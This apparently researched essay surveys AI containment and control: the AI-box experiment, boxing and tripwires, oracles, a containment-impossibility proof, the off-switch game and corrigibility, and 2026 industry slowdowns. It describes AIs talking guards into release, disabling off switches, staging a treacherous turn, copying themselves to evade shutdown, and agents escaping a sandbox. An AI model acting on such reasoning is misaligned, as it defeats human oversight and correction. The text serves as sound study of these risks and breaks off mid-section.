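In the early 2000s, Yudkowsky kept meeting people who proposed keeping a superintelligent AI in a box. He answered that the strength of the box hardly mattered because "Humans are not secure", and that an AI much more intelligent than its guards would talk one of them into letting it out. They replied that nothing it said could change their minds once they had firmly decided. So he offered to play the AI himself over a private chat channel, and to pay the person playing the guard $10 if he couldn't persuade them to let him out.

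Yudkowsky published a detailed set of rules, of which these matter most:

- The two players talk for at least two hours, and the guard, called the gatekeeper, has to keep talking.
- The gatekeeper may resist in any way, including bad logic, flat refusal or dropping out of character.
- The AI player may lie, but may not offer or threaten anything in the real world.
- The AI player wins only if the gatekeeper knowingly decides to let it out. Tricking someone into typing the words doesn't count.
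- Neither player ever reveals what happened, apart from the result.

He wrote most of this down after the first two games. Those had only two agreed rules, secrecy and the two-hour minimum, though he says he kept to the AI player's rules anyway.

Nathan Russell, the first gatekeeper, let Yudkowsky out in March 2002. The second, David McFadzean, knew about that result but still couldn't imagine what even a superhuman AI could say to persuade him. He let Yudkowsky out in July, which cost him $20. In *Shut up and do the impossible!* (2008), Yudkowsky describes three later games against people who offered him thousands of dollars if he could persuade them. He won one, lost the next two and then stopped, because "I didn't like the person I turned into when I started to lose." The only hint he gives about his method is that there was no clever trick.

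Yudkowsky rightly calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". They do count against people who were sure that nothing could persuade them, since two such people gave in to an ordinary human. But we can't tell from five games how often a real guard would give in. In the first two, opening the box cost the gatekeeper no more than a $20 prize. In the other three it cost thousands of dollars, and two of the gatekeepers kept it shut. That could be luck, or it could mean that people resist better when they have more to lose, as a real guard would. But a real guard would also face something much more persuasive than Yudkowsky.

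He insisted on secrecy because he expected anyone who read a transcript to say that they wouldn't have fallen for it. That is a good reason in a bet, but the secrecy makes the results nearly useless to anyone else. Without a transcript, nobody else can judge whether the words that worked in a game would work on someone guarding a real AI. A player may also have reasons to lose that a guard wouldn't. Others have since tried the experiment. The Alignment Forum's reference page *AI Boxing (Containment)* lists 26 trials that Justin Corwin ran and a game with a published log.

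### Why prisoners rarely talk their way out

No competent organisation would guard something dangerous the way Yudkowsky's rules require, with one gatekeeper who alone decides whether to release it and can't ask friends for advice.

This criticism comes up in Byzantine Laser's *The AI Box Experiment*, a discussion on a forum for the role-playing game *Eclipse Phase*. A member called Arenamontanus passes on a colleague's counterexample from real prisons. Many prisoners presumably argue for their release, but very few get out that way, because no single guard makes the decision. Prisons have rules about who may leave and penalize guards who break them, and the guard at the front gate may never have spoken to the prisoner. Another member points out that psychologists talk to prisoners all the time without holding the keys.

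Yudkowsky won three games out of five, so as a rough estimate, suppose an AI has a 60 percent chance of persuading any one guard. If three guards must all agree to release it, and each decides independently, the chance falls to about 22 percent. With ten guards, it falls to about 0.6 percent.

But people who work together don't decide independently, and an argument that persuades one of them may persuade the rest. An AI would also get more than one try. With a 1 percent chance of persuading the whole group on any given day, it would have about a 95 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 300 days.

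Prisoners are also no more intelligent than the people who run the prison. Arenamontanus accepts that an institution might not hold a superintelligence, and adds that "freeing" an AI needn't mean opening the box, since people might follow its advice. A prison makes no money by releasing inmates, but a company would have spent a fortune on its boxed superintelligence and would have a strong reason to let it out, whether or not the AI asked.

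The experiment is therefore a good argument against relying on one confident person, but it is much weaker evidence about how a well-run institution would do. An institution's success would depend partly on whether it wants to keep the AI contained.

### Other ways to limit an AI

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* divides methods of controlling a superintelligence into motivation selection, which gives the AI safe goals, and capability control, which limits what it can do, whatever its goals are. Boxing is a form of capability control, as are three other methods that Danaher describes in a summary published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies.

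| Method | How it is supposed to work | Why Bostrom doubts it |
|---|---|---|
| Boxing | Cut the AI off physically, and restrict the information that goes in and out | The seal may have gaps that nobody thought of, and guards are open to manipulation |
| Incentives | Arrange things so that the AI gets what it wants only by cooperating | The AI may not trust people to keep rewarding it, and people may not be able to tell whether its work is good for them |
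| Stunting | Give the AI slow hardware, little memory or very little data | Too much stunting leaves an ordinary program, and too little leaves a dangerous one |
| Tripwires | Watch for warning signs, and shut the project down if they appear | The AI may find a way round them, and impatient developers may weaken them |

Stunting an AI is harder than it sounds because, if it is clever, it can infer a lot from a little information. For example, engineers might give an AI only facts about the chemistry of small proteins and expect it to know about nothing else. But those facts could contain clues about the people who collected them and what they wanted to know. Tripwires rely on people being able to shut the AI down.

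*Superintelligence 13* (2014), a reading-group guide to the same chapter, says that most of these methods only delay the danger. If one company keeps its superintelligence in a box, a less careful company may build another and release it. The guide compares capability control to slowing AI research, which helps while people look for a better solution but isn't a solution itself. It adds that this view may be too pessimistic, because a boxed AI might do enough useful work to help people reach a safer position. In the discussion below the guide, a political scientist complains that people who write about controlling AI keep saying "we", when politics always includes "them".

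### A perfect seal would make the AI useless

In a 2010 paper that also defended the intelligence explosion, Chalmers considered the most thorough kind of box. Engineers would create the AI inside a simulated world and watch it from outside. The AI could do anything in there, including designing better AIs, but it could not affect our world. Chalmers called this ideal the "leakproof singularity" and then argued that it is "impossible, or at least pointless", because the AI is of no use or interest unless it has some effect on us. We must at least look at it, and once we look, information has leaked out of the simulation and may change what we do.

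The box would also have to keep information from getting in. An AI that had read human books could work out how people think and then behave in whatever way would get its overseers to let it out. Even a simulated world with no books in it would contain hints about its designers.

This was a very demanding condition in 2010, and AI companies have since done the opposite. Language models learn from text that includes books on psychology and computer security, and probably Yudkowsky's rules for the AI-box experiment. Companies could in principle start again with a model that knew nothing about people, but it couldn't do most of what people now pay for.

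Chalmers concluded that a superintelligence would almost certainly get out if it wanted to. The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge had come to a similar view in 1993. He asked readers to imagine being confined to their own house by masters who thought a million times more slowly than they did. If the masters took one minute to read a message, their prisoner would have nearly two years to plan the next one. Vinge had little doubt that the prisoner would eventually think of "helpful advice" that would also set them free.

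Neither argument shows that boxes are useless. Chalmers thought they were much more likely to work on early AI, which might be no more intelligent than its guards, so he recommended using simulated worlds. An AI doesn't become superintelligent the moment someone turns it on, so a box that holds for a few months could let researchers study a system while they still understand it better than it understands them.

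### An AI that only answers questions

In *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012), Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom examined the oracle, an AI built only to answer questions, as a compromise. People might ask it how to cure a disease, then decide for themselves whether to follow the answer. A box would limit an oracle's usefulness less than that of other kinds of AI, because an oracle has little need to act in the outside world. In *Human Compatible*, Russell wrote that if developers knew superintelligence was only ten years away, they should build an oracle with no internet access and tight limits on its answers, rather than an AI that acts for itself.

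How much an oracle can help depends on how much it is allowed to say. Twenty yes-or-no answers are enough to pick out one possibility from about a million, so an oracle limited to twenty could still help a doctor choose between known treatments. But suppose the cure is a new protein made of 100 amino acids, each of which can be any of 20 kinds. Describing it would take at least 433 yes-or-no answers, and the doctor still wouldn't know why it was supposed to work. An oracle that could write a page of text could describe the protein and explain it, but it would also have far more room to mislead.

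| What the AI may do | What people get | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing that anyone can observe | Nothing | Almost nothing |
| Answer yes or no | Slow help with narrow questions | People act on a false answer |
| Write text | Designs, explanations and advice | People believe a persuasive lie, or follow advice they don't understand |
| Act through the internet | Finished work | Anything the AI is able to do online |

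Each row is more useful than the one above it and also more dangerous. Engineers can improve this tradeoff, for instance by checking answers more carefully, but they can't eliminate it, because the AI helps people by affecting the world and could harm them the same way.

An oracle could also have goals of its own. Russell points out that it would have a reason to want more computing power to answer hard questions, and perhaps control over which questions people asked. Its answers change the world whenever someone follows them, so it might pursue a goal through its readers without leaving the box. Researchers have since proposed oracles that would gain nothing by manipulating their users, but nobody has been able to try such a design on a superintelligence. Armstrong (2013), in *Risks and Mitigation Strategies for Oracle AI*, doesn't consider oracles particularly safe, but calls them "strictly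 safer than general AIs".

People would be safest asking a boxed oracle questions whose answers they can check without trusting it. A computer can check every step of a mathematical proof, so a valid proof from a malicious oracle is as good as one from an honest one. A new drug is harder to check, because a clinical trial can show that it works for two years but not what it does after twenty. The only way to check a plan for running the world economy until 2060 would be to follow it. Much of what people hope to get from superintelligence is closer to the economic plan than to the proof.

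### A proof that containment is impossible?

Researchers could test an AI in its box before deciding whether to release it. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy thinks they should never let it out, and one reason is that good behaviour in the box could be the start of a treacherous turn. In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues try to prove mathematically that no test could be guaranteed to give the right answer.

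The argument starts from the halting problem, which is to determine, for every program and every input, whether the program will stop or run forever. Turing showed in the 1930s that this problem is unsolvable. If a perfect checker could solve it, a programmer could write a program, called Contrary, that reads the text of any program and uses the checker to determine whether that program would stop if it received its own text as input. Contrary would then run forever if the answer was "stops", and stop if the answer was "runs forever". Given its own text, Contrary would do the opposite of whatever the checker predicted, so a perfect checker can't exist.

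Alfonseca and colleagues use this to show that a perfect harm-checker can't exist either.

1. Suppose there were a program, Harm(R, D), that always worked out correctly whether running program R on data D would harm people.
2. Take any program T and any input I, and write a new program with two steps. It runs T on I, and if T ever finishes, it does something harmful.
3. T runs inside the computer and has no effect on anyone. So the new program harms people if T stops, and harms nobody if T runs forever.
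4. Running Harm on the new program would therefore reveal whether T stops.
5. T and I could be anything, so Harm would solve the halting problem. That is impossible, so Harm can't exist.

For example, T could search for an even number above 2 that isn't the sum of two primes, and stop if it found one. To work out whether the new program was safe, the harm-checker would have to settle Goldbach's conjecture, which mathematicians have struggled with for centuries.

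To apply this to AI, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligence could run any program and that it could do at least one harmful thing. Judging whether it is safe would then mean judging every possible program, so they conclude that nobody can solve the containment problem.

The theorem is correct, but it shows much less than the title suggests. Researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) take the dangers of AI very seriously, but their *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) argues that engineers don't need a method that works on every program, because they only have to check the one they built. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is easy to predict. Similarly, no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but people can still prove Pythagoras's theorem. Engineers have even proved that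 an operating system does what its designers specified.

Alfonseca and colleagues expected this reply, so they assumed that a superintelligence could run any program. CSER answers that being able to run a program is different from running it. A person with a pencil and enough paper could carry out any program by hand, but nobody thinks this makes people impossible to predict in principle. Engineers could also design an AI that didn't run arbitrary programs, and it could still outperform people at everything they care about.

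One of the paper's own examples supports CSER. A Turing machine is a very simple imaginary computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. Among all the machines with a given number of internal states that eventually stop, a "busy beaver" is one that writes the most symbols. No program can identify the busy beavers of every size, and when the paper came out, nobody had managed it even for machines with five states. The best candidate, found in 1989, stopped after 47,176,870 steps, but about forty other machines had resisted analysis. In 2024, an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled every remaining case and proved that no five-state machine runs for longer before stopping. The general problem is still unsolvable, but people solved the case in front of them. (It gets harder very quickly. The record six-state machine in the paper runs for a number of steps that is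 more than 36,000 digits long.)

The proof also rules out only a perfect checker, one that blocks every harmful program and allows every harmless one. A more cautious checker could block anything it couldn't show to be safe. It would sometimes block a harmless program, which would make the AI less useful, but the proof doesn't show that it would ever let a harmful one through. Step 3 relies on the assumption that a program with no effect on the outside world is harmless, and under that assumption a perfect seal would work.

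Alfonseca and colleagues accept that people might make the chance of error very low, though never zero. They also admit nobody can prove that opening an app on a phone won't set off a chain of events that launches nuclear missiles, and people use their phones anyway. But they doubt the same attitude would be wise with a superintelligence, because it would learn and adapt.

That doubt is reasonable, but it doesn't follow from the theorem. Engineers can verify an operating system because other engineers wrote it in a checkable form and stated exactly what it was supposed to do. Nobody wrote a language model that way, and nobody can state exactly what counts as harming people. CSER accepts that a complex AI could be unpredictable in practice, and calls this a great potential source of risk. The obstacle to checking a particular superintelligence is therefore how little people understand the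 systems they train, which, unlike the halting problem, research could change.

### What AI companies actually do

Even if a box could work, the leading AI systems aren't in one. More than a billion people use AI, and they constantly give it information and act on its answers. Companies also sell agents that can browse the web, run programs and send messages.

Companies test new models in restricted environments called sandboxes. Some models have stayed inside, while others, such as the OpenAI agents that went on to attack Hugging Face, have got out. But a sandbox is usually a stage on the way to release, because companies build models for customers who want to use them outside it. People who proposed boxing in 2002 pictured cautious scientists deciding whether to let the AI out at all.

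Companies connect their AIs to the internet mostly because a boxed AI, though safer, is less useful. An AI that can book a flight is worth more to a customer than one that can only recommend it, so a company that kept its AI in a box would lose business to one that didn't. Connecting today's systems hasn't been an obvious mistake, since they aren't superintelligent and the benefits have been large. But people no longer keep AIs in a box by default, so they would have to change course to box a superintelligence.

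A defender of boxing could reply that companies might release weaker models and box the first really dangerous one. Biologists do something similar when they study ordinary bacteria on an open bench and keep the deadliest viruses in sealed laboratories. This way of boxing is the most sensible version of the proposal, and a government could require it by law.

Confinement works only if people recognise the dangerous model before connecting it to anything. Biologists usually know which virus they have, but AI improves a little with each new model, so there may be no obvious point at which to start confining it. Alfonseca and colleagues argue that computability theory makes it impossible to tell whether a machine is superintelligent. That argument has the same flaw as their main one, since researchers only have to judge the machine in front of them rather than every possible machine. But the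 researchers' tests could still miss an ability that a model is hiding, or one that it gains only when someone gives it better tools.

Companies also use their best models internally before releasing them, including to work on code for training the next model. A company that boxed its most capable AI would have to stop using it for that work, while its competitors kept using theirs.

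## Could people just switch it off?

Companies haven't isolated their AIs from the outside world, but every AI still runs on electricity that people supply. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) quotes a 1951 BBC lecture in which Turing mentioned "turning off the power at strategic moments". Turing said people ought to feel humbled even if this kept the machines subservient. In 2016, someone asked Eric Schmidt, then chairman of Google's parent company, about an AI that wiped out humanity. He replied, "Don't you think humans would notice this happening?" and said he expected them to turn the computers off.

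This works on nearly every other machine. With a superintelligence, three things could get in the way:

- The AI may have reasons to prevent it, since it can't achieve most goals once it is off.
- People may not notice that they need to do it.
- They may depend on the AI so heavily that they can't bring themselves to do it.

Engineers might remove the first obstacle with a better design. The other two depend at least as much on how people behave.

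### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues asked whether an AI could have a reason to keep its own off switch. In their model, a robot wants whatever is best for the person in charge but isn't certain what that is. It has a plan and three options. It can carry out the plan at once, without consulting the person. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can tell the person about the plan and wait for them to either let it go ahead or switch the robot off.

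Suppose an AI thinks its plan has a 95 percent chance of being worth +10 to the person and a 5 percent chance of being worth −20. The expected value of acting at once is

0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × (−20) = 8.5

If the AI waits, and the person always judges rightly, the good plan goes ahead and the bad one doesn't:

0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 0 = 9.5

So the AI does better by deferring, even though it is already 95 percent sure that its plan is good. Nobody has to program it to obey. It has a reason to leave the switch with the person, because the person knows something it doesn't. A random shutdown wouldn't help, because it would be as likely to stop a good plan as a bad one.

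Now suppose the person makes the wrong decision 10 percent of the time, whether the plan is good or bad:

0.95 × 0.9 × 10 + 0.05 × 0.1 × (−20) = 8.45

That is slightly less than 8.5, so the AI prefers to act without asking. Most of the loss comes from the person stopping good plans by mistake, which accounts for an average loss of 0.95. Letting bad plans through accounts for only 0.1.

The result also depends on how confident the AI is.

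| AI's confidence that the plan is good | Value of acting at once | Value of deferring to someone who errs 10% of the time | Highest error rate at which the AI would still defer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 6.8 | 33% |
| 95% | 8.5 | 8.45 | 9.5% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 8.89 | 2% |
| 100% | 10 | 9 | 0% |

The bottom row illustrates a result from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, who prove that an AI that is certain what someone wants will defer only if that person never makes a mistake. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for an AI that estimates people's preferences from what they tell it. If people are fallible, the AI has to be uncertain, or it will disable the switch.

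This is a problem for anyone who hopes to switch off a superintelligence, which would probably be more confident than today's AI and would have good reason to think that people make mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. No responsible designer would give the child a button that stops the car, and our judgment might be as poor compared with a superintelligence's as the toddler's is compared with the car's.

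They are more optimistic than a flat 10 percent error rate would suggest, because they assume that people make most of their mistakes when little is at stake. In the example above, if a person wrongly stopped a tenth of the good plans but caught every bad one, the value of deferring would rise to 8.55, and the AI would wait after all. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) calls that assumption unrealistic and works out what the AI would do for any pattern of human error.

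Engineers can't solve the problem by making an AI extremely unsure of what people want, because it then couldn't come up with plans worth approving. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this drawback gets worse as the AI has more options to choose from. They also point out that in their game, the AI can learn what the person wants only by leaving the switch alone. A real AI might disable the switch, learn this some other way, and then decide for itself what to do.

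### When the AI knows more, or has the wrong goal

The person in the original game knows everything relevant that the AI knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop this assumption. In their example, you ask an AI to delete some files. You know whether your computer runs version 1 or version 2 of its operating system, but the AI doesn't. The AI knows whether its code was written for version 1 or version 2, but you don't. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

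| | Code for version 1 | Code for version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Your computer runs version 1 | +3 | −5 (it crashes) |
| Your computer runs version 2 | −1 (nothing happens) | +5 |

If the AI always asks first, you do best to say yes only if you have version 2, and the average result is 1. If the AI instead runs the version 1 code without asking, and asks only about the version 2 code, the average is 1.75. So the best AI for you would bypass you half the time, even if you never made an error of judgement and it had exactly your goals.

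The problem disappears if either of you can tell the other everything they know. That is easy with two facts about a computer, but a superintelligence might know far more than it could explain. Partial fixes can also backfire. Garber and colleagues prove that giving the person more information, or the AI less, sometimes makes the AI defer *less*. *Human Control* (2023) sets out conditions that would guarantee an AI of this kind shuts down when it should. Two of them are that people never ask for a shutdown they don't need, and that the AI knows everything those people can see. Neither is likely to hold all the time.

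You might reasonably be happy for the AI to bypass you when it deletes your files, but you come out ahead only because it is right about what you want. People want an off switch mainly for when it is wrong. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how badly bypassing people can go in that case. In a slightly simplified version of its example, a risky plan is worth 2 to half of an AI's users and −50 to the other half, while a safe plan is worth 1 to everyone. There is a 10 percent chance that a programmer has got a plus or minus sign wrong, in which case the AI would value the risky plan at +54 for the users it would actually harm.

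The faulty AI is still uncertain, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues recommend, but only about which kind of user it has. It rates the risky plan as better for both kinds, so nothing a user says can change its plan, including an order to shut down. This happens to 5 percent of users, and the average loss is 2.5, more than the 2 that any user can gain. Carey therefore argues that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' theorems are no substitute for a working shutdown button, because the button is meant for when everything else has failed.

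Their game also assumes an AI that is trying to help. If premise 3 is true and an AI ends up with some other final goal, such as making paperclips, it has no reason to care what a person's attempt to switch it off reveals about human preferences. The game is therefore a proposal for how to build an AI, and it doesn't predict how AIs built in other ways will behave.

### Making an AI that accepts correction

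Researchers call an AI corrigible if it lets people correct it or shut it down. Soares, Yudkowsky and two colleagues set out the problem in 2015, and Carey lists their requirements. A corrigible AI would

- shut down when people press the button,
- have no reason to stop them from pressing it,
- have no reason to press it itself, and
- build other AIs only if they obey shutdown commands too.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) adds that the AI has to do its job well the rest of the time, because otherwise an object that does nothing would qualify.

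It is hard to meet all of these at once. Engineers could force the AI to obey a shutdown command regardless of its goals. This works in the simplest version of Carey's example, where the user orders the safe plan and, if the AI starts on the risky one instead, shuts it down before it does any harm. But a faulty AI that expects this will look for a way to keep the user from reaching the button. If engineers offer it a large reward for shutting down, it will try to shut down even when it is working properly, which makes it useless.

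Armstrong proposed a subtler idea in 2010, which is to give the AI exactly as much reward for shutting down as it would expect to get by carrying on. It should then be indifferent to whether the button is pressed. But in Carey's version, even the smallest side benefit from disabling the button is enough to make the AI disable it. If the AI could use the button's parts for something else, it will take the button apart. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, Soares and colleagues could at best make an AI indifferent between disabling its off switch and switching itself off, which isn't what people want from an assistant.

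The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes another approach, which is to build an AI that acts as though nobody will ever shut it down. Some learning methods produce this behavior naturally, and an AI that never considers a shutdown won't plan to prevent one. This may suit a warehouse robot, but it is hard to imagine a superintelligence that has read much of the internet never considering its own off switch.

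All this work assumes that an AI maximises a score, which may not be true of today's language models. Companies try to train them to accept correction much as they train them to be polite, and this might work better than the mathematics suggests. But training often fails to carry over to unfamiliar situations, and in some experiments, models have interfered with attempts to shut them down. Carey and the others have shown that an AI won't become corrigible just because it is intelligent and means well, but nobody has proved that a corrigible superintelligence is impossible.

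### Noticing in time, and being able to afford it

Schmidt assumed that people would notice an AI trying to exterminate them. They probably would, but perhaps too late, because an AI planning a treacherous turn would behave well until it no longer needed to. There might also be no single machine to turn off. Swoboda and colleagues expect a superintelligence to prepare for a shutdown by leaving copies of itself on many networks, or by convincing people that something terrible will happen if they turn it off.

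People do sometimes notice a problem in time. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in 2026, Altman said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause its model training, and called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). That supports Schmidt, up to a point. But these agents were far from superintelligent, and they had already broken into another company's systems by the time OpenAI paused training.

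Dependence is a more ordinary problem, and it doesn't require a scheming AI. Swoboda and colleagues warn that a superintelligence might embed itself so deeply in power grids, banking and communications that shutting it down would cause widespread disruption. Its customers could easily create the same dependence by building it into these systems themselves. If a country's electricity supply relied on an AI that engineers suspected of hiding something, switching it off would cause an immediate blackout, and their suspicion may well be wrong. After two blackouts caused by false alarms, officials would be slow to order another shutdown.

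People can at least prepare for this problem. Hospitals keep backup generators for power cuts, and a power company could likewise keep a slower system that runs without AI and practise using it. That costs money every year and looks wasteful until someone needs it.

### Many chances to step in

Some people argue that even if an off switch might fail at the last moment, people will have had plenty of earlier chances to stop. Swoboda and colleagues call this the "checkpoints for intervention" argument and quote Pinker's short version, that the way to deal with a malevolent, tamperproof "Doomsday Computer" is not to build one. Blake Richards and three co-authors argued at greater length in 2023 that a superintelligence would need people to supply its energy and computer chips, so it would want to preserve us, much as we have reason to preserve the plants that make our oxygen. It could do without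 us only in a fully automated economy, and people could change their minds many times before building one.

Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the argument like this.

1. A superintelligence could threaten humanity only after the world had passed several checkpoints.
2. These include building it, giving up control of the resources it needs, automating the whole economy, giving it access to weapons of mass destruction, and failing to shut it down.
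3. At every checkpoint, people have an opportunity to intervene.
4. So people are able to prevent the disaster.

Some people think it would be too late to stop a superintelligence once it had been built. It could make its own money on the financial markets and hack into weapons systems, so withholding money or access might not stop it. Deciding not to build it is more promising, but that works only if people recognise the danger beforehand and every developer agrees not to build it. Developers are often surprised by what their models can do, and no leading lab joined when an open letter in 2023 called for a six-month pause.

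Intermediate checkpoints could still help, because people could set them up before superintelligence exists. Governments can decide today to keep AI away from nuclear weapons, and companies can decide how much of their business to automate while the AI is still no match for them. A superintelligence might eventually get around these precautions, but it would have more work to do, and people would have more time to notice.

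The argument has a bigger problem in its last step. It shows that people can intervene, which almost nobody denies, but the optimist needs to show that they will. Having many checkpoints helps less than it seems to. If people had an even chance of stopping at each of five checkpoints, regardless of what they did at the others, they would go past all five without stopping only about 3 percent of the time. But the competition that pushes a company past the first checkpoint will still be there at the second, and will probably be stronger.

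### The delay of November 2026

Anthropic's decision to delay a training run is a good test because the company acted before anything had gone wrong. On 30 November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it had delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that the company wanted time to improve its security and the model's alignment, and will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

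So a leading company can slow down voluntarily, though the response to the 2023 letter gave little reason to expect it. Anthropic's shares rose almost 16 percent that day, so investors did not punish the company for slowing down.

However, the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, estimates from its model that the six-week delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

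The group also estimated the effect of a waiting period between training a new model and using it for AI research. Amodei proposed 60 to 90 days for the whole industry, and Anthropic is trying 14.

| Measure | Median delay to full automation of AI research | Median delay to automation of nearly all office work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait for every new model | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90-day wait for every new model | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

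Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model and found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months. Researchers would carry on with the previous AI, which is only slightly worse. Amodei had hoped slowing down might gain an extra year or two. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the industry to a car doing 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and likens Anthropic's 14-day offer to slowing to 85.

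These estimates come from a single model of a process nobody has seen, and they measure only how much later dangerous AI would arrive. Six weeks of security work could be worth having even if dangerous AI arrived no later. Outsiders also can't easily tell how much Anthropic gave up. One commenter on StanislavKrym's LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) wondered whether the company had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another pointed out that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety.

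And slowing down is much easier than switching off. Anthropic's existing models kept running, its customers lost nothing they already had, and no AI was trying to stop the company. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still calls a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might get ahead. But he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China, and so would probably need an international agreement.

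Many people in the AI industry also want governments to make slowing down possible. In *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies said that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to slow everyone down together. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

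## Is the worry hype, or a distraction from present harms?

When employees of AI companies ask for help slowing down their own industry, many people wonder whether they have a commercial motive. This kind of objection concerns the people who worry, or the political effects of their worry, rather than any of the five premises. It still matters because hardly anyone can check the whole argument alone. Most people have to decide whom to believe and which problems should get money and attention first.

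### Are the warnings a sales pitch?

AI companies have spent enormous sums and need investors to think they are building the most powerful technology in history. Warning that AI could end civilisation helps make it sound that powerful. In *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, Serazio (2026) writes, "If AI can wipe out civilization, it can surely handle some work emails". Serazio, who studies media at Boston College, thinks a warning can be sincere and still work as an advertisement, and he doesn't accuse anyone of lying.

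Other critics suspect that the warnings are a bid for rules that favour established AI companies. An article in The Conversation points out that many of the prominent people calling for regulation have ties to these companies, and that competitors can copy ChatGPT because nearly all the research behind it is public. Rules that only a rich company could afford to follow would keep those competitors out.

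In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, an essay in the magazine *Noema*, O'Sullivan combines the two suspicions. He argues that company leaders who warn of catastrophe are casting themselves as the only people responsible enough to prevent it, a role that requires vast investment and very little oversight. His best evidence comes from OpenAI, whose board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 because it doubted his candour. Employees whom the company had recruited with talk of saving humanity threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them, and Altman returned. O'Sullivan concludes that profit was always the motive.

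If he is right, the risk argument gets stronger. The board's job was to restrain the company, and it lost its first serious fight. That should discourage anyone who hopes that people will switch off a dangerous but profitable AI.

Critics also ask why company leaders keep building AI if they believe their own warnings. In 2023, many of these leaders signed a statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) argues that anyone who expects existing systems or their immediate successors to wipe us out should shut down their data centres. Company leaders have been more willing to warn of the risk than to accept a ban. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Endorsement of the Oct 2025 Superintelligence Statement* (2025), fifteen employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed a call to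 prohibit superintelligence until it is safe, but none of those companies' leaders did.

AI builders who warn about the risk usually answer that if careful people stop, careless people will get there first. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) that this amounts to speeding up because "we are the good guys", and says an outsider might ask whether the builders belong to "some kind of death cult". But people often act against what they sincerely believe, as when smokers keep smoking even though they know it kills.

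### When do motives matter?

A company that sells burglar alarms profits from fear of burglary, but burglars exist. Its motives hardly matter when it quotes crime figures that customers can look up, but they matter a lot when it asks customers to take its word that a gang has moved into the area.

Readers can check most of the risk argument for themselves. Anyone can look for a mistake in Bostrom's reasoning about instrumental goals, and what he gains from the argument doesn't affect whether it is sound. Some company warnings are harder to check. *Is AI safety a smokescreen?* (Legum, 2026) reports Dario Amodei's warning in September 2026 that AI might be able to take over "the entire internet" within a year, and perhaps in as little as six months. Amodei has seen models that the public hasn't, so readers have to take his warning partly on trust, and it is fair to ask what he gains by making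 it.

Suppose you think a danger is equally likely to be real or imaginary, and then someone warns you about it. How much you should change your mind depends on how likely they were to warn you in each case.

| Who gives the warning | Chance they would warn if the danger is real | Chance they would warn if it isn't | Chance the danger is real, given the warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone who would say it anyway, because fear sells | 90% | 90% | 50% |
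| Someone who gains a little from saying it | 90% | 60% | 60% |
| Someone who loses a fortune by saying it | 30% | 3% | 91% |

The numbers are invented, but the top row shows a common mistake, which is to treat a company's warning as evidence that the danger is imaginary. If the company would issue the same warning whether or not the danger is real, the warning isn't evidence either way.

Reassurances deserve the same suspicion. Swoboda and colleagues note that tobacco and energy companies have typically played down the risks of their products. In *Big bang, low bar*, the philosopher Price (2024) recalls that the day before the space shuttle *Challenger* launched in 1986, engineers warned that the seals on its rockets might fail in the cold. Their managers overruled them under pressure from NASA, and all seven crew members died. NASA's management had aimed for a risk of 1 in 100,000, while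 NASA's engineers put it at about 1 in 100. Price says attacks on the motives of people who give warnings are irrelevant unless they bear on the credibility of the advice. He adds that the worse a disaster would be, the less likely it has to be before people should take it seriously.

### Alexander's case against a corporate plot

*AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) describes three theories about why AI companies warn of extinction: to make their products sound powerful, to distract people from present harms, and to get rules that shut out competitors. Alexander calls all three "clearly false" and gives three reasons.

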